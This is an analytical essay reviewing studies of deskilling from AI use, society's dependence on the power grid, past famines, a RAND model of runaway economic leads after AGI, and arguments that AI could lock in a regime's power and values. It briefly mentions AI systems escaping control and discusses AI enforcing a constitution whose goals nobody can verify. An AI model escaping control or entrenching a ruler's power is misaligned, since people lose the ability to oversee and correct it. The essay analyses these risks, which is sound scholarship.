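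Even brief use of AI can make people perform worse without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu and colleagues gave 354 people fifteen fraction problems. One group had an AI assistant for the first twelve only, while the other worked alone throughout. Across this and their other trials, with 1,222 people in all, those who had used AI for about ten minutes did worse without it and gave up more often. A randomized trial with programmers, summarised in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), found that those with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library.

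Not every trial finds that AI assistance reduces skill. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports no significant difference between learners who had an AI assistant and those who did not, though those who handed it whole questions did worse later. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. That comparison is weak because people who find puzzles hard are more likely to ask for help.

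These studies mostly show that people learn less when AI does the work for them. The best evidence on whether experts also lose skills they already have comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths on the doctor's screen. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a Polish study of experienced doctors, who found growths called adenomas in 28.4 per cent of unassisted examinations before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

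*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found sizeable polyps in 28.3 per cent of examinations before, 26.7 per cent with AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Less experienced doctors improved while they had AI, then returned to about their starting level without it.

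Chance alone can't easily explain the difference between the two results. A fall as large as the Polish one would correspond to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just below the Norwegian range of 0.76 to 1.12 for experienced doctors. But the studies counted different kinds of growth. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much, and they each used it for only about 180 examinations.

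Other evidence on whether people keep their skills after automation is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 2025 that customer-support staff who had used AI suggestions kept some of their gains during software outages. Pilots may be a better guide to rare emergencies. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), automation left pilots' manual flying skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. The weakened skills are the ones in Battu's model, and people would need them if the machines stopped.

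The evidence is fairly strong that learners who let AI answer for them learn less, and mixed on whether experts lose what they know. Studies have not yet tested the tipping point, which would require following people through years of heavy AI use and then seeing whether their skill returned.

### A day without electricity, and a year

Electricity is an older case of dependence, and people long ago gave up most of the equipment and habits that would let them do without it. At 12.33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Spain's grid had lost about 15 gigawatts of generation, some 60 per cent of demand, in five seconds. The region had plenty of energy, and European grid operators later traced the collapse to rising voltage, which made one power station after another disconnect.

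Trains stopped between stations, card payments failed and mobile networks gradually lost service as their batteries ran down. Several people died, including members of one family poisoned by fumes from a generator. Engineers restarted the Spanish grid using electricity from France and Morocco and hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power, and nearly everyone had power again by the next morning. Spain's main employers' association put the cost at about €1.6 billion, which is 0.1 per cent of the country's annual output, or a little over a third of one day's.

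The loss was small partly because the outage was short, little equipment was damaged, the neighbouring grids still worked, and people could postpone much of what they had planned. None of this would be true if a war, a solar storm or a large cyberattack destroyed transformers across a continent. In 2011 the German parliament's technology assessment office studied what would happen in a blackout lasting at least two weeks across several German states. It concluded that within a few days the authorities would no longer be able to supply everyone with essential goods. Petrol pumps need electricity, so lorries would stop and shops would run out of food.

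Food would become harder to grow as well as to deliver. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf and colleagues (2024) estimated how far the world's maize, rice, soybean and wheat yields would fall if industry stopped everywhere. They modelled how current yields depend on fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, then removed those inputs from the model. In the first year, while farmers could ration their stocks, yields fell by 15 to 37 per cent, depending on the crop. Once stocks ran out, the loss reached 35 to 48 per cent. Parts of Europe and the Americas lost up to three-quarters of their yields, while most African countries lost much less because their farmers use fewer of these inputs.

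About a third of all crop calories go to animal feed, and people could offset some of this loss by eating those crops instead. But the estimates cover only harvests, and a city can starve even when there is enough grain if lorries stop delivering it. The estimates also extrapolate to conditions that no country has experienced in modern times, so they are a better guide to which regions are most exposed than to the size of the loss.

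The often-quoted warning that nine in ten Americans would die within a year of losing the grid has little evidence behind it. At a 2008 hearing, a congressman cited the figure, which came from a novel, to William Graham, the head of a government commission on electromagnetic attack. Graham thought it was in the right range because a rural economy might support about 30 million people. That comparison ignores adaptation, including help from abroad.

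### Bad harvests

Rural economies were fragile too. A medieval English farmer might harvest four grains of wheat for each one sown and had to keep one as seed, which left three to eat. If the harvest was a quarter below normal, the farmer reaped three grains and could eat only two, a 33 per cent loss of food.

Rising prices made a poor harvest worse for anyone who had to buy grain. Estimates from the 1690s, usually credited to the English statistician Gregory King, suggest that a harvest one-fifth below normal raised the price of grain by 80 per cent, and that a harvest half the normal size raised it by 450 per cent. A family that usually spent half its income on bread would have needed 90 per cent of its income to buy the same amount after a one-fifth shortfall. Grain had a low elasticity of substitution and a very large cost share, a more dangerous combination than oil or gas has today.

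The French famine of 1693–94 killed more than a million people out of a little over 20 million. As late as 1866–68, about 8 per cent of Finland's population died in a famine. Railways, steamships and fertiliser later made peacetime famine almost unknown in rich countries. Mechanisation replaced a frequent, mostly regional danger with a rare one that could affect a whole continent.

Whether that was a good exchange depends on odds that nobody knows. Suppose harvest failures killed 5 per cent of a population every fifty years, an average of 0.1 per cent a year. A grid collapse that killed half the population would have to happen once every 500 years to match that, before counting the benefits of electricity in the other years. Rural societies did have the advantage that survivors still had the skills and usually the tools to plant again the next spring.

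### When an early lead lasts

A country with all its skills and a working grid may still be unable to change course if a rival has pulled too far ahead. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) modelled two blocs competing after the arrival of AGI. The leader starts with better AI, wider use of it and more hardware, and keeps this head start for three months to two years. Sytsma then examines whether the gaps close or grow.

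Technological leads fade as rivals copy them. But wider use of AI produces experience that improves it, and better AI spreads to more uses. When hardware is plentiful and a lead in technology would fade if left alone, the gap grows if

learning from use × effect of quality on use > fading of the technology lead × fading of the lead in use

If both leads fade at 20 per cent a year, the right-hand side is 0.04. If each feedback on the left is 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If each is 0.3, the product is 0.09 and the gap widens. A richer leader can also spend more on hardware, which adds another feedback.

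Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The follower caught up in about a fifth of them. The leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within twenty years in 39 to 62 per cent of them, depending on the head start and the speed of investment. A gap that large requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year.

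These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range of values used in the simulations. The simulations drew the rate at which a technology lead grows or fades from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, so in five-eighths of them better AI directly sped up its own improvement, which is known as an intelligence explosion. In the model, that alone is enough to make the gap grow, and runs with an intelligence explosion produced 96 per cent of the 100-fold gaps. The follower caught up in just over half of the remaining runs. The results are therefore more informative about what follows from an intelligence explosion than about how likely one is.

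The follower's best chance is to act early. Sytsma tested a package of measures to restrict the leader's access to chips and slow its expansion, starting once the leader was five times richer. The strongest version prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 per cent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 per cent of the cases with one. The first figure is based on just over 80 cases.

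The model assumes that AI can do all human work, so it has no lasting bottlenecks, although Sytsma finds that a gap can still grow when AI is an imperfect substitute for human work. The model also leaves out alliances and AI systems that escape control. The report's preface describes falling behind as "essentially permanent", but its conclusion leaves open the possibility that advantages can reverse, and a twenty-year simulation cannot support a stronger claim than that.

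### Lock-in of power and values

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could let an institution pursue the same goals for millions of years or more. They call a feature of society locked in once its long-run outcome, previously uncertain, has become much less uncertain, which is different from an economy being locked into a fuel or a keyboard.

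In Arthur's model, nobody has to defend the leading technology, and a cheap enough substitute can displace it. Values last because the people in charge, who could change course, do not want to and stop others from doing so. A cheaper substitute would not change that. This kind of lock-in lasts only as long as a group or an AI system holds on to power, keeps the same aims and can defeat every challenger.

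Rulers have never managed this for long, partly because they die and their successors want different things. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, explains how AI could remove that limit. A government that dominated the world could train an AI to understand and enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and army, and store copies in many places. Officials could later reload the original to check that the working AIs still had the same goals after learning and changing.

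Keeping several copies of a text makes it possible to preserve it exactly. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of an error in a given year, the chance that a majority of three are wrong is about 0.03 per cent, and the keepers can repair a faulty copy by comparing it with the other two. Churches and dynasties had no way to check their founders' intentions this exactly.

MacAskill also argues that a regime need not start out secure for centuries to last that long. Leaders who are safe for ten years can use that time to make themselves safe for another twenty, then forty, and so on, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". If they have a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period, they have a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten periods, or more than 10,000 years. If each period stayed at ten years, their chance of lasting even 500 years would be about half a per cent. The argument therefore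 depends on whether leaders can use each period of security to secure a longer one.

MacAskill expects new technology to remove several causes of change, including the death of rulers, rebellion and eventually invention. He answers the objection that history has always been in flux, and that the effects of what people do now will therefore not last, by comparing history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles. The analogy shows that past change does not guarantee future change. But the ball settles because friction slows it down, and whether politics has an equivalent is the point in dispute.

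In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case that this could be the most important century in history, and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". A reader of MacAskill's summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, objects that people who can redesign themselves and their descendants will change faster, not slower. MacAskill answers that some would use the same tools to make their beliefs unshakeable. Both seem possible, and the outcome would depend on who held power when the tools became available.

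Rivals are another obstacle to lock-in. Riedel's definition, given in *What is lock-in?*, requires a single decision-maker at the top of the world order. MacAskill thinks countries could also lock in their own systems if defence became much easier than attack, or bind each other with treaties that AI enforces. Either would require them to trust that the AI had the goals they intended, which nobody can yet verify reliably.

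Handing work or decisions to AI is not enough to create this kind of lock-in. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people may keep the right to decide, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Losing these becomes permanent only if people have no realistic way to recover them. The loss of skills that Battu describes would make recovery harder, but people could still teach those skills again if nobody prevented it.

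A regime enforced by AI would depend on new chips and steady electricity, so to rule for centuries it would have to keep lithography machines, chip factories and power grids working. MacAskill expects advanced technology to predict and manage most disasters, and he may be right. Until it can, a long power failure that starved the regime's subjects would also shut down the system that enforced its rule.
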